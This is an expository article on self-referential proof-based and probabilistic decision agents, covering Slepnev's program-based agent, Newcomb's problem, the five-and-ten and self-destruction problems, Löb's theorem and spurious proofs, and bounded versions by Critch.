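# Self-referential reasoning in decision procedures: proof-based and probabilistic agents

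## What is a decision procedure that reasons about itself?

A decision procedure is a rule for choosing one act out of several. A precise enough rule can be written as a computer program. Some of these programs choose by working out what would follow from each act, using a model of the world that includes the program itself. Their reasoning is self-referential because one of the facts they reason about is their own choice. The literature, which draws on decision theory and mathematical logic, deals with two main types. A proof-based agent searches for formal proofs about what each act implies. A probabilistic agent assigns probabilities to the possible results of each act and takes the act with the best probability-weighted average result. A well-known fault of proof-based agents is that they can find a valid proof that a good act has a bad result, when the proof holds only because the agent,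 having found it, does not take the act. Much of the work in this area is about how to repair this fault and whether probabilistic agents share it.

Most theories of choice avoid self-reference by placing the chooser outside the world. They treat the world as a function from acts to outcomes, and the best act is the one with the best outcome. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to playing a video game, where the player presses buttons and watches the screen without ever having to think about their own brain. An agent that is part of its own world has no such function, because its choice is one of the facts about the world it is trying to model.

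Slepnev's blog post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) gives a very small formal version of this situation, with two programs. The program agent() returns a number that stands for an act. The program world() calls agent() somewhere in its code and returns a number, the utility, which measures how good the outcome is. Both programs are deterministic and take no input, so world() returns the same number every time it runs. The agent has access to the source code of both programs, so it lacks no information in the ordinary sense. Its task is to make the utility as high as possible, for many different worlds that its designer has not seen, and it can do this only by choosing its own output.

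### Programs with access to their own source code

A program can contain its own source code without needing an endless series of copies within copies. The technique is called quining, after the logician W. V. O. Quine. Arbital's *Quine* describes it as writing a recipe for substituting a string into a program and then applying the recipe to itself. The University of Waterloo's lecture notes *Recursion Theorem* give a two-line example in Python. The first line stores a string containing the text of both lines, with a placeholder where the string itself belongs. The second line prints the string with a quoted copy of it in the placeholder, which reproduces the exact text of the program.

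A program can do more with its own description than print it. For any program M that takes a program's description and an input x, the recursion theorem guarantees a program Q that, given only x, does what M would do with Q's description and x. Q has a front part and a back part. The front part writes out a description of the back part. The back part uses that description to reconstruct the front part, joins the two, and passes the result to M. The Waterloo notes summarize this as "Every Turing machine can obtain its own description", where a Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. A programmer can therefore write agent() as if it could read its own source code and that of world().

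### Peano arithmetic and the limits of its proofs

The agent also needs a way to draw conclusions from source code. Proof-based agents do this in a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. As presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, PA has seven basic axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. Induction supplies a separate axiom for each property that the language of arithmetic can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can still check whether a given statement is one.

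A theory of numbers can express facts about programs because programs are strings of symbols, and a fixed code can assign each string a number, called its Gödel number. "agent() returns 1" then becomes a statement of arithmetic. If a program halts, PA can prove what it returns by verifying the run step by step.

Proofs are strings too, so PA can also express facts about its own proofs. A computer can check whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m, and PA has a formula for that relation. "Some number codes a proof of S" is therefore an arithmetical sentence, which logicians abbreviate as □S. If S is "agent() returns 1", then S is about what a program does, while □S is about whether S has a proof in PA.

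The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* lists three conditions that the box satisfies in PA:

1. If PA proves S, then PA proves □S.
2. PA proves □(S → T) → (□S → □T). Given a proof of "if S then T" and a proof of S, one can put them together into a proof of T.
3. PA proves □S → □□S. This is condition 1 again, now established inside PA.

The list does not include □S → S, meaning that whatever PA proves is true, because PA does not prove this in general. The clearest case is when S is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, so PA cannot prove this statement if it is consistent.

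The diagonal lemma, a method much like quining, yields a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬□G, so G holds exactly when PA has no proof of it. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G by condition 1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. The three conditions let PA formalize this reasoning, so PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G, which PA can prove only if it is inconsistent.

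This is no reason to doubt PA. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the statement of its own consistency, so a proof in PA that PA is consistent would give no reason to trust it. Anyone who trusts PA can add its consistency as a new axiom. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the resulting theory PA+1. It proves that PA is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends the limit from contradictions to all sentences. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the theorem as the basic form of self-reference for an algorithm that counts its own output as part of the universe.

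### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev's agent runs as follows.

1. It goes through formal proofs, up to some maximum length.
2. Whenever a proof ends in a theorem of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U", for some act A and some utility U, it records the pair. (The double sign is programmers' notation for "equals".)
3. When the search is over, it finds the largest U on its list and returns the A that goes with it.

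Here, "implies" means material implication, so "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, whatever B is.

Slepnev tried the agent on Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. There are two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both, and a reliable predictor has already forecast which it will do. If the forecast was "one box", the predictor put the million in, and if it was "both", the predictor left the box empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the four combinations:

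| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational.

We can write the problem as the following program, where 1 means "one box" and 2 means "both". The predictor is perfect because it forecasts the agent's choice by running the agent.

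```
def world():
    forecast = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

If agent()==1, the forecast is 1, the opaque box holds 1,000,000, the agent leaves the other box alone, and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent()==2, the forecast is 2, the opaque box is empty, and world() returns 1,000. Both results are easy to prove without analyzing the code inside agent(). The proofs use only the fact that the two calls return the same value, which rules out the $0 and $1,001,000 cells of the table. The agent adds "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000" and "agent()==2 implies world()==1000" to its list, then returns 1 and gets the million.

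A commenter on the post observed that a world this simple can be handled with less computation by replacing every call to agent() with 1, running the result, doing the same with 2, and comparing the outcomes. Proof search is useful when the dependence is harder to see. If the predictor instead runs agent2(), a differently written program that always returns the same value as agent(), substitution leaves the forecast unchanged, as if it were unrelated to the choice, and recommends taking both boxes. An agent that can prove that the two programs return the same value still finds the right pair of theorems.

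### How one program can compare several acts

This agent is deterministic, so in Newcomb's problem it returns 1 and could no more return 2 than a correct calculator could give 5 for 2 + 2. The statement "agent()==2" is false as a matter of arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the general problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A deterministic procedure selects exactly one act, but to select it well it has to evaluate the others, so it must consider a world in which a deterministic part of that world does something it does not actually do.

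The difficulty arises for Slepnev's agent because a false statement materially implies everything. If "agent()==2" is false, then "agent()==2 implies world()==10000000" is true. If the agent found a proof of that implication, it would take both boxes, expecting ten million.

The agent avoids this because it acts on the theorem with the largest figure it finds, and so makes that theorem's first half true. Suppose the search found the theorem in question and none with a higher figure. The agent would return 2. PA could verify the run, so it would prove agent()==2 and, with the theorem, that world() returns 10,000,000. But PA could also verify that world() returns 1,000, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, no such proof exists, even though the sentence is true.

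The agent has its own source code and has proved that act 1 yields a million and act 2 yields a thousand. If it could also prove that it will return 1, it could conclude that agent()==2 is false and therefore implies ten million, which would undermine its comparison of the two acts. Readers explained in the comments why this doesn't happen. To prove that it will return 1, the agent must first show that the search will not later find a theorem giving act 2 a higher payoff, and that depends on the consistency of PA, which PA does not prove. Another proof traces the agent's run from start to finish, but it has to record the entire search, so it is too long for the search to reach.

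So the agent can treat both acts as open because it cannot prove, within its limits, which one it will take. Slepnev offered this modest idea as a "workable concept of 'could'" for deterministic programs. Another commenter imagined a search that finds "agent()==1 implies world()==5" and "agent()==2 implies world()==1000". The agent returns 2, so the 1,000 must be correct, but the 5 need not be. The theorem about act 1 is true merely because its first half is false, and it would be just as true with any other number in place of the 5. The commenter doubted that this would cause trouble for Slepnev's algorithm, but it means that a theorem about a rejected act need not be a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if the agent had taken that act.

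### Agents that weigh probabilities

Proof is a demanding standard, and most of decision theory uses probabilities instead. A probabilistic agent computes the expected utility of each act, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the act with the highest. An act that yields a utility of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 3. A comment under Slepnev's post adapts his design to probabilities with few changes. The agent calls a function that returns the probability of a logical statement, applies it to every combination of act and utility, and adds up the results. The question of which probabilities to use for an act remains open.

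Evidential decision theory rates an act by its expected utility, using the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes the act. Some authors call this conditional expected utility. An act therefore rates higher if it is evidence of good outcomes, whether or not it causes them. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so the theory recommends taking one.

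Causal decision theory counts only what an act would cause. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as cutting the act's links to its own causes in a causal model, setting the act by hand, and following the effects forward. The contents of the opaque box are not among those effects, so by this calculation taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the chance that it holds the million.

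## How can a reward for self-destruction mislead such an agent?

Suppose someone offers an agent a reward of 1 unit of utility if it destroys itself. Destruction costs the agent 100, so accepting has a total utility of −99, while declining has a utility of 0. This self-destruction offer should be an easy choice, and the right answer is to decline. In the style of Slepnev's programs, with accept and decline standing for the two numbers that agent() can return, the offer looks like this:

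```
def world():
    if agent() == accept:
        return 1 - 100
    return 0
```

Two theorems follow directly from this code, whatever agent() contains: "agent()==accept implies world()==-99" and "agent()==decline implies world()==0". We can shorten them to accept → U = −99 and decline → U = 0, where U is the number that world() returns. An agent that finds these two theorems and no others will correctly decline. It would go wrong only if it also found a theorem that gives accepting a very high utility or declining a very low one.

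The offer is the five-and-ten problem with higher stakes. In the usual version, an agent that values only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it should take the $10. Much of this debate took place on the discussion site LessWrong, where the post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* includes a lethal variant in which the agent can drink coffee for a utility of 1 or kill itself for a utility of −100. The higher stakes don't change the logic, because the size of the loss doesn't affect whether a proof is valid.

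### Drescher's argument: the chosen act must be the better one

There are two well-known informal arguments by which an agent might talk itself into the worse act. The older one comes from the computer scientist Gary Drescher. He imagined an agent that knows some facts about the world and about itself, draws inferences from them, and picks the act that implies the best set of facts. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, quotes his example. The agent can choose among acts A1, A2 and so on, and each act is worth its own number. The agent starts with A7 and correctly values it at 7. Then it turns to A6 and reasons as follows:

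1. Suppose I choose A6.
2. I always choose the act with the highest value.
3. A7 has a value of 7.
4. So A6 must have a value of at least 7.

When offered a reward for self-destruction, the agent starts by supposing that it accepts. It knows that declining is worth 0 and that it maximizes utility, so it infers that accepting must be worth at least 0. The five-and-ten problem uses the same reasoning, though people often give it a slightly stronger conclusion, that $5 must be more money than $10. The argument only shows that $5 must be at least as much, since a maximizer may pick either of two equal acts.

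The inference is reasonable for an observer. Someone who knows that a friend always picks the best dish on the menu learns something about the soup when the friend orders it. The agent, however, already has the payoffs. It holds three statements that cannot all be true: it accepts, accepting is worth less than declining, and it always takes the best act. Drescher's agent keeps the first and third and gives up the second, which it needed to make the choice. It could instead have given up the third. A commenter on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* prefers this solution, arguing that "I am a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim, and that an agent that takes $5 over $10 has just learned that the claim is false.

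Yudkowsky's solution is to cut the agent's output off from whatever produced it before working out the consequences, so that supposing A6 implies nothing about why the agent chose it. Drescher replied that the example was only a "simple illustration" of a more general point. Anyone who reasons about an act that may not happen has to specify which facts to hold fixed and which to let vary, and the meaning of "if" depends on that choice.

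### Armstrong's argument: a false statement implies anything

The other argument comes from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, and it is about an agent much like Slepnev's. The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives it for the two bills and notes that some people call it the "heavy ghost" problem. For the self-destruction offer it would go like this:

1. Declining is worth more than accepting.
2. So I will never accept.
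3. So "I accept" is false.
4. A false statement implies anything, so "if I accept, the utility is a billion" is true.
5. A billion is the highest utility on offer, so I accept.

Here the agent concludes that it will not accept, rather than supposing that it accepts and then looking for a reason. This conclusion makes accepting look very good. Step 4 is correct for material implication, the only kind of "if" that the agent uses.

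### Which one is the five-and-ten problem?

A LessWrong reader quoted Armstrong's text as the explanation of the five-and-ten problem. Another reader objected that the text described a different problem, which Slepnev had already dealt with in at least one setting. The objector said that in the real five-and-ten problem, an agent supposes that it takes the $5 and infers that $5 must be more than $10, which is Drescher's argument with dollar bills. The wiki entry now lists both as versions of the five-and-ten problem.

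The name probably dates from the same period as Drescher's example. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, already treats it as established and links to its possible origin, a comment under Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. But Fallenstein uses the name for yet another case, in which an agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would give it only $1. Demski and Garrabrant, who cite Fallenstein's note, use the name in much the same way, for an agent that takes the $5 because of the theorem "If I take the $10, I get $0".

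So the literature uses one name for three errors. Drescher's agent overrates the bad act because it assumes that its choices are good. Armstrong's agent overrates the bad act because it is sure that it won't take it. Fallenstein's agent values the bad act correctly but underrates the good one. Another commenter on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* regards these differences as secondary. For this commenter, the problem is what the agent could be thinking in the world where it takes the $5, and what it should make of that thinking while it is still deciding, whichever algorithm it uses. The commenter adds that a breakdown is not inevitable, so each algorithm has to be examined separately.

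### What happens when the agent assumes that it maximizes utility

Both Drescher's argument and Armstrong's use the premise that the agent always takes the best act. One reader of Slepnev's post tried to write the agent's whole situation down as a few axioms, including this premise. Roughly, the axiom was: if one act implies a certain utility, and another act implies a lower one, then the agent does not take the second act. The reader thought that the resulting system was free of contradictions. A reply pointed out that it was not, and the self-destruction offer shows why:

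1. We have decline → U = 0 and accept → U = −99. By the axiom, the agent does not accept.
2. Since "the agent accepts" is false, accept → U = 1,000,000,000 is true.
3. We now have accept → U = 1,000,000,000 and decline → U = 0. By the axiom, the agent does not decline.
4. But the agent must do one or the other, which is a contradiction.

With material implication, an act that the agent does not take implies every utility at once, so the axiom rules out every act. The axiom sounds harmless because in ordinary speech "this act implies a lower utility" describes what the act would bring about. The reply concluded that the rule connecting arguments to acts should not be part of the theory in which the agent looks for arguments. People can use the rule from outside the theory to check whether the agent is doing well.

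Slepnev's agent has no such axiom, so it would have to derive the premise from its own source code. PA can prove from the code that if the agent accepts, then its search has found a theorem of the form accept → U = u, where u is at least as high as any figure it found for declining. Drescher's argument also needs the step from "the search found a proof that accepting is worth u" to "accepting is worth u". That step is an instance of □S → S, which PA does not prove in general. Because the agent's search has a length limit, one could in principle settle this instance in PA by checking every proof up to the limit, but the resulting proof would be far too long for the search to reach. So this agent can't use Drescher's argument to show that accepting is worth at least 0.

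### Why proving "I will not accept" would make the agent accept

Armstrong's argument works only if the agent proves that it will not accept. Suppose it finds such a proof a few lines shorter than the limit. A slightly longer proof then shows that accept → U = 1,000,000,000, and the agent adds this to its list. If it then accepts, PA can verify the run and prove that it accepts, which contradicts the first proof, as with the ten million in Newcomb's problem. If it declines, its list must contain a theorem that gives declining a utility of at least a billion. PA can verify that the agent declines, so this theorem contradicts decline → U = 0. Either way, PA is inconsistent.

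Therefore, if PA is consistent, the search never finds a proof of "I will not accept". The sentence is still true for a consistent agent with the two easy theorems on its list, because that agent declines. Armstrong's argument wrongly moves from "it is true that I will not accept" to "I have proved that I will not accept". An agent that collects all the proofs it can reach and takes the highest figure can't make that move, because finding the proof would make it accept. The wiki entry similarly notes that an algorithm's vulnerability depends on what it can deduce about itself.

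### Why each act has only one provable utility

A comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* uses a closely related argument to show that the agent's list never contains two different figures for the same act. Let x be the act the agent takes and y an act it does not take.

1. The agent took x, so the highest figure on the list for y is no higher than the highest figure for x.
2. There is only one figure for x. If there were two, PA could verify that the agent takes x and would then prove that world() returns two different numbers.
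3. There is only one figure for y. If there were two, PA could prove that taking y leads to a contradiction, and therefore that y implies any figure at all. The list would include a figure for y higher than the one for x, which step 1 rules out.

*Controlling Constant Programs*, a post from the same year, considers an agent that proves both that act 2 gives 1,000 and that it gives 2,000. The agent could then derive a contradiction from act 2. Normally this can't happen, so the consequences of every act look to the agent like a consistent description of a possible world.

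For the self-destruction offer, the search easily finds accept → U = −99 and decline → U = 0. If each act can have only one figure, the list cannot also include a billion for accepting or a terrible figure for declining, so the agent correctly declines.

The guarantee depends on the consistency of PA in steps 2 and 3, but not in step 1, which only restates the agent's rule for choosing. Step 2 depends on it directly, because an inconsistent theory could prove that world() returns two different numbers. Step 3 depends on it indirectly, because it compares the figures for y with a fixed figure for x. In an inconsistent theory, every figure would be provable for x too, so neither act would have a reliable advantage. Step 3 can also fail if the search finds the second figure for y just before the length limit, because the slightly longer proof of a huge figure may not fit.

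A person who trusts PA can follow these steps to predict that the agent will decline. As in Newcomb's problem, the agent can't make that prediction within its search. This limitation is useful, because the prediction would put the agent at step 2 of Armstrong's argument.

### The remaining gap: a proof that declining is terrible

The argument shows that each act has at most one utility value, but not that the value for a rejected act is correct, since a theorem about such an act is true whatever value it contains. The self-destruction offer was safe only because the search found decline → U = 0, which ruled out any other value for declining.

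Suppose that the search does not find that theorem. The code of world() might be so complicated that the shortest proof exceeds the limit, or the agent might stop searching before it gets there. Suppose also that the search finds these two theorems:

- accept → U = −99
- decline → U = −1,000

The agent compares −99 with −1,000 and accepts. The first theorem is correct, and the second is also true because the agent does not decline. PA can verify the run, prove that the agent accepts, and derive the second theorem from that. Each act is assigned only one value, and PA remains consistent. The agent nevertheless destroys itself to avoid a loss that declining would not have caused.

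Fallenstein describes the same pattern for the two bills. An agent that takes the $5 could have proved that the $5 gives it 5 and that the $10 gives it 1, and this is "not obviously inconsistent". *Decision Theories*, a 2012 post about programs competing in a tournament, describes a version in which a program gets $1 for output a and $10 for output b. The program proves that its output is a, then that a gives $1, then that b gives $0, and so it outputs a. This sequence would not mislead Slepnev's agent. If that agent proved that its output is a, it would keep searching, find a proof that b gives a billion, and output b, which would make PA inconsistent. The program in *Decision Theories* is vulnerable because it stops as soon as it has a figure for each output, so the result depends on which proofs it finds first.

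The commenter who suggested a probabilistic version of Slepnev's agent noticed that true claims can still mislead it. In their example, world() returns 1,000 if the agent chooses act 1 and 5 if it chooses act 2. A malicious adviser could give high probability to two claims, that if the agent chooses act 1 it gets 1, and that if it chooses act 2 it gets 5. The agent would then choose act 2 and get 995 less than it could have. Both claims would be true, the first only because the agent didn't choose act 1.

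An agent can be misled in this way only if it compares the act it takes with acts it does not take. Fallenstein contrasts Slepnev's design with a satisficer, which takes an act once it has proved that the act is good enough, for example that it gives a utility of at least 7. A satisficer relies only on a theorem about the act it takes, so the theorem's condition is true and the agent gets at least the utility it proved it would get. But it may get much less than it could have.

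Giving the agent a safe default does not rule out this mistake. Fallenstein considers a meliorizer, an agent that sticks to a fallback act unless it can prove that some other act is better. For the self-destruction offer, the natural fallback is to decline. But if the meliorizer proves accept → U = −99 and decline → U = −1,000, it has its proof that accepting is better, so it accepts. Once it has accepted, the false figure for declining does not make its theory inconsistent.

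In a simple world the correct proofs are usually short, so the agent has a good chance of finding them first. A comment under *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* makes this point but warns that the agent isn't guaranteed to find them first, and that the risk grows as the world gets more complicated. Consistency allows for a proof that declining is terrible, but doesn't guarantee that one exists. The theorem would be true only because the agent accepts, and the agent would accept only because it had found the theorem, so the proof would have to establish its conclusion without assuming what the agent will do.

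## How does Löb's theorem let a bad choice justify itself?

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that a proof of some sentence would make the sentence true, then PA can prove the sentence itself. "Declining is terrible" can be such a sentence, in which case PA can prove it without assuming what the agent will do.

### The theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

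By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □S → S only for the sentences S that it proves anyway, even though anyone who trusts PA believes □S → S for every sentence S. The condition is therefore harder to meet than it looks. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which S is a contradiction.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct a self-referring sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to □Ψ → S. In words, Ψ is "if this sentence has a proof in PA, then S". It resembles the sentence in Curry's paradox, "if this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese". Suppose the Curry sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so the moon is made of cheese. This shows that if the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and the moon is made of cheese. Löb's proof follows the same steps with "has a proof" in place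 of "is true". This change blocks the paradox because the step from "S has a proof" to "S" is no longer automatic and requires the assumption □S → S.

The conditions in the last column are the three provability conditions from the first section.

| Line | Formula | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → S) | Ψ holds exactly when a proof of Ψ would imply S. | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(Ψ → (□Ψ → S)) | The left-to-right half of line 1 has a proof. | Condition 1 |
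| 3 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → S) | If Ψ has a proof, so does "□Ψ implies S". | Condition 2 |
| 4 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □S) | If Ψ has a proof, and □Ψ has one too, then S has a proof. | Condition 2 again |
| 5 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | If Ψ has a proof, then □Ψ has one too. | Condition 3 |
| 6 | □Ψ → □S | If Ψ has a proof, so does S. | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □S → S | If S has a proof, S is true. | The assumption |
| 8 | □Ψ → S | If Ψ has a proof, S is true. | Lines 6 and 7 |
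| 9 | Ψ | Ψ is true. | Lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □Ψ | Ψ has a proof. | Condition 1, from line 9 |
| 11 | S | S is true. | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for every sentence S, and the proof uses the assumption only at line 7. Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1, so combining a proof of line 8 with line 1 gives a proof of Ψ. That proof satisfies the condition in line 8, so S follows.

Many readers can check every line of the proof and still feel that they have missed the point. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, concede that Ψ is abstract and hard to relate to the agents in their examples. They conjecture that there is a more direct proof that refers to itself as a whole: "This is a proof of S, so □S; by assumption □S → S; therefore S." They list this as an open problem.

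### How the agent comes to accept

The agent in this example is a version of Fallenstein's meliorizer, with declining as the fallback:

1. It searches for a proof of any sentence of the form "accept → U = x and decline → U = y" in which x is greater than y.
2. If it finds one, it stops searching and accepts.
3. Otherwise it declines.

Demski and Garrabrant analyze the same design with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Their agent takes the $10 unless it proves a comparison in which taking the $5 gives more. Requiring a proof makes the design look cautious. Suppose for now that the proof search has no length limit.

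Let S be the sentence "accept → U = −99 and decline → U = −1,000". PA can reason about the agent's code as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. Then the search reaches that proof, unless it stops earlier at another comparison that favors accepting. In both cases the agent accepts.
3. When the agent accepts, world() returns −99. So "accept → U = −99" is true.
4. The agent does not decline. So "decline → U = −1,000" is true, because its condition is false.
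5. Therefore S is true.

These steps prove □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The search then finds a proof that favors accepting, and the agent destroys itself for a reward of 1.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It is valid, but only because it stops the agent from declining. None of the five steps depends on the actual payoff from declining, so the proof would still work if declining earned a million. It would also work with any figure below −99 in place of the −1,000.

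PA also proves the correct comparison, in which declining gives 0. It can prove both figures for declining because it also proves that the agent won't decline. The correct comparison doesn't help, because the agent searches only for reasons to leave its fallback. Demski and Garrabrant describe the error as stable, because everything the agent has proved is true and further reasoning will not overturn it.

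This argument fails for Slepnev's 2010 agent. Even with a proof of S, the agent would have "decline → U = 0" on its list and would not accept. Step 2 therefore fails, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

### How the order of the search decides which act loses

The meliorizer treats its two acts differently, because it looks only for comparisons that favor accepting. Suppose the agent instead looks for comparisons that favor declining, and accepts if it finds none. It then finds the correct comparison and declines. Löb's theorem still produces spurious proofs, but now they are about accepting. For example, the agent can prove "accept → U = −1,000,000 and decline → U = 0", where the first conditional is true because the agent does not accept. The false figure does no harm, since accepting is the worse act anyway.

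Reversing the search order also changes which bill the agent takes. An agent that looks first for proofs that the $5 is better takes the $5, and one that looks first for proofs that the $10 is better takes the $10. The order affects which theorems can be proved because they are about the agent's own act, which depends on the order. In ordinary mathematics, the order of a search affects only how long it takes to find a theorem.

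Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by giving their agent a default. They then consider a more even-handed agent, which accepts any full comparison of the two acts and takes whichever act is better according to the first one it finds. If this agent searches short proofs first, it soon finds the correct comparison in a simple world, so it takes the $10 and would decline the self-destruction offer.

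### A searcher that wants only one proof

Proof search can also go wrong when the agent leaves it to another program. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012, writing as cousin_it) constructed an agent that checks every proof it receives and still makes the wrong choice. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever act the agent's earlier self would have committed to.) Slepnev credits Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT, and wrote the post in response to two readers who had asked for a formal example.

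In the example, the agent gets a utility of 5 if it returns 1, and 10 if it returns anything else. The agent receives a proof as input. It takes an act if the proof is valid and shows that the act gives a utility of u and that not taking it gives at most u. Otherwise, the agent solves the problem in its own way.

The proof has to be about what the agent does when it receives that same proof, but a text cannot contain a full copy of itself along with other material. Slepnev solves this by adding a program Q that outputs the proof. The proof can then describe the agent's input as the output of Q, whose code is short.

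Q searches for a proof of a single sentence, X: "if the agent returns 1 when given Q's output, the utility is 5, and if it does not, the utility is at most 5". Quining allows Q and X to refer to each other. The rest follows the same pattern as before:

1. Suppose that X has a proof. Then Q finds it and passes it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds that it is valid, and returns 1.
3. The utility is 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because its condition is false.
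4. So □X → X has a proof, and by Löb's theorem X has one too.

Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. The proof is valid and X is true, so no part of the system has malfunctioned. Slepnev concludes that it isn't enough for a proof searcher to return only valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead an agent to any act.

Vladimir Nesov, one of the two readers who had asked for the example, said Q is dangerous because it accepts only a spurious argument, ignoring the natural ones, and because the agent acts on what Q finds. An ordinary searcher would accept any proof that some act is best. Nesov called Q's pickiness "motivated skepticism" and found it striking that this is enough to make the spurious proof exist, since one might have expected Q to search forever and find nothing. He also saw a warning about "Oracle AI", a system that only answers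 questions, because a person who took its answers seriously could be argued into anything.

A searcher can also be biased by accident. Suppose that the world runs a long calculation before it returns the 10. The natural proof that the 10 is better then has to include this calculation, which makes it much longer. The spurious proof doesn't depend on the calculation, so it stays about the same length. A designer might sensibly have the searcher start with acts that are likely to have short proofs, and the searcher may then find the spurious proof first. Demski and Garrabrant likewise expect that the shortest proof their even-handed agent can find will be spurious if the world is hard enough to predict.

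Slepnev also points out that if the complicated branch returns 0 instead of 10, an agent with this searcher may choose the right act because of a spurious proof. So a good choice is no evidence that the agent compared its acts correctly.

### Can the agent prove the key step?

All these arguments depend on a proof of □S → S. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* doubts that an agent could find one, and argues that there are two ways to understand the agent, neither of which gives an interesting result.

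On one reading, the agent stops at the first full comparison it finds, whichever act that comparison favors. A proof of S then does not settle what the agent does, because the search might first find a proof that favors the other act. The agent would have to prove that no such proof comes earlier. The obvious way is to prove that a provable statement never has a shorter disproof, but the agent cannot prove this. On the other reading, the agent looks only for a proof of S. It can then prove □S → S, but only because its programmer told it to look for a proof of one arbitrary sentence and take the $5 on finding it, rather than to get the most money.

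The first half of this objection is correct. In the simple self-destruction offer, if an even-handed agent finds the correct comparison first, it declines. PA can verify the run, so it proves that the agent declines and gets 0. This contradicts S, so S has no proof if PA is consistent.

Slepnev raised the same difficulty in 2012 under the post about Q. A reader there proposed a series of worlds, trying to show that one could mislead an agent that does its own searching and acts on the first proof it finds. In several of them, the world program also runs a proof search and changes the payoffs depending on the result. Slepnev kept asking why the agent could not find a different proof earlier, or how the agent could rule this out without assuming that PA is consistent. The reader withdrew some of the proposals, and none of the others led to an agreed proof. So an even-handed agent may find a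 spurious proof first, depending on the lengths of the proofs. Demski and Garrabrant's claim about complicated worlds is plausible, but Löb's theorem alone does not establish it.

The second half of the objection does not hold for the meliorizer. That agent acts on any comparison in which accepting comes out ahead, rather than looking for one arbitrary sentence. If it finds another such comparison before S, it still accepts, so it need not prove that S comes first. It also declines if it finds nothing, so the bad act is not built into its design. The sentence □S → S is provable if every proof that could stop the search leads to the same act. Any agent with a fallback and one alternative meets this condition, and it is natural to give a fallback to an agent that must act even when its search fails.

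### Searches with a length limit

Another objection is that real programs cannot search forever. The box in Löb's theorem covers proofs of every length, but a real agent only checks proofs up to some length, say k characters. If the shortest proof of S is longer than that, the agent declines. Raising the limit might not help, because an agent with a different limit is a different program. S then becomes a different sentence, and its shortest proof could again be too long.

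Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for limited searches. Write □ₖS for "S has a proof of at most k characters". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough, in a sense explained below. The theorem is:

- If PA proves that, for every k, a proof of p(k) with at most f(k) characters would make p(k) true,
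- then there is a threshold such that PA proves p(k) for every k above it.

For the self-destruction offer, p(k) is the sentence S for a meliorizer whose limit is k characters, and f(k) is k. If S has a proof within the limit, the agent finds that proof or another that favors accepting, so it accepts and S is true. The theorem therefore applies, and every meliorizer with a large enough limit accepts. A meliorizer with a tiny limit finds no proof and declines, so in this problem a higher limit can lead to a worse choice.

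Critch's proof follows the eleven lines above, with a length attached to every box. The self-referring sentence Ψ(k) becomes "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows more slowly than f. Lengths matter at two points:

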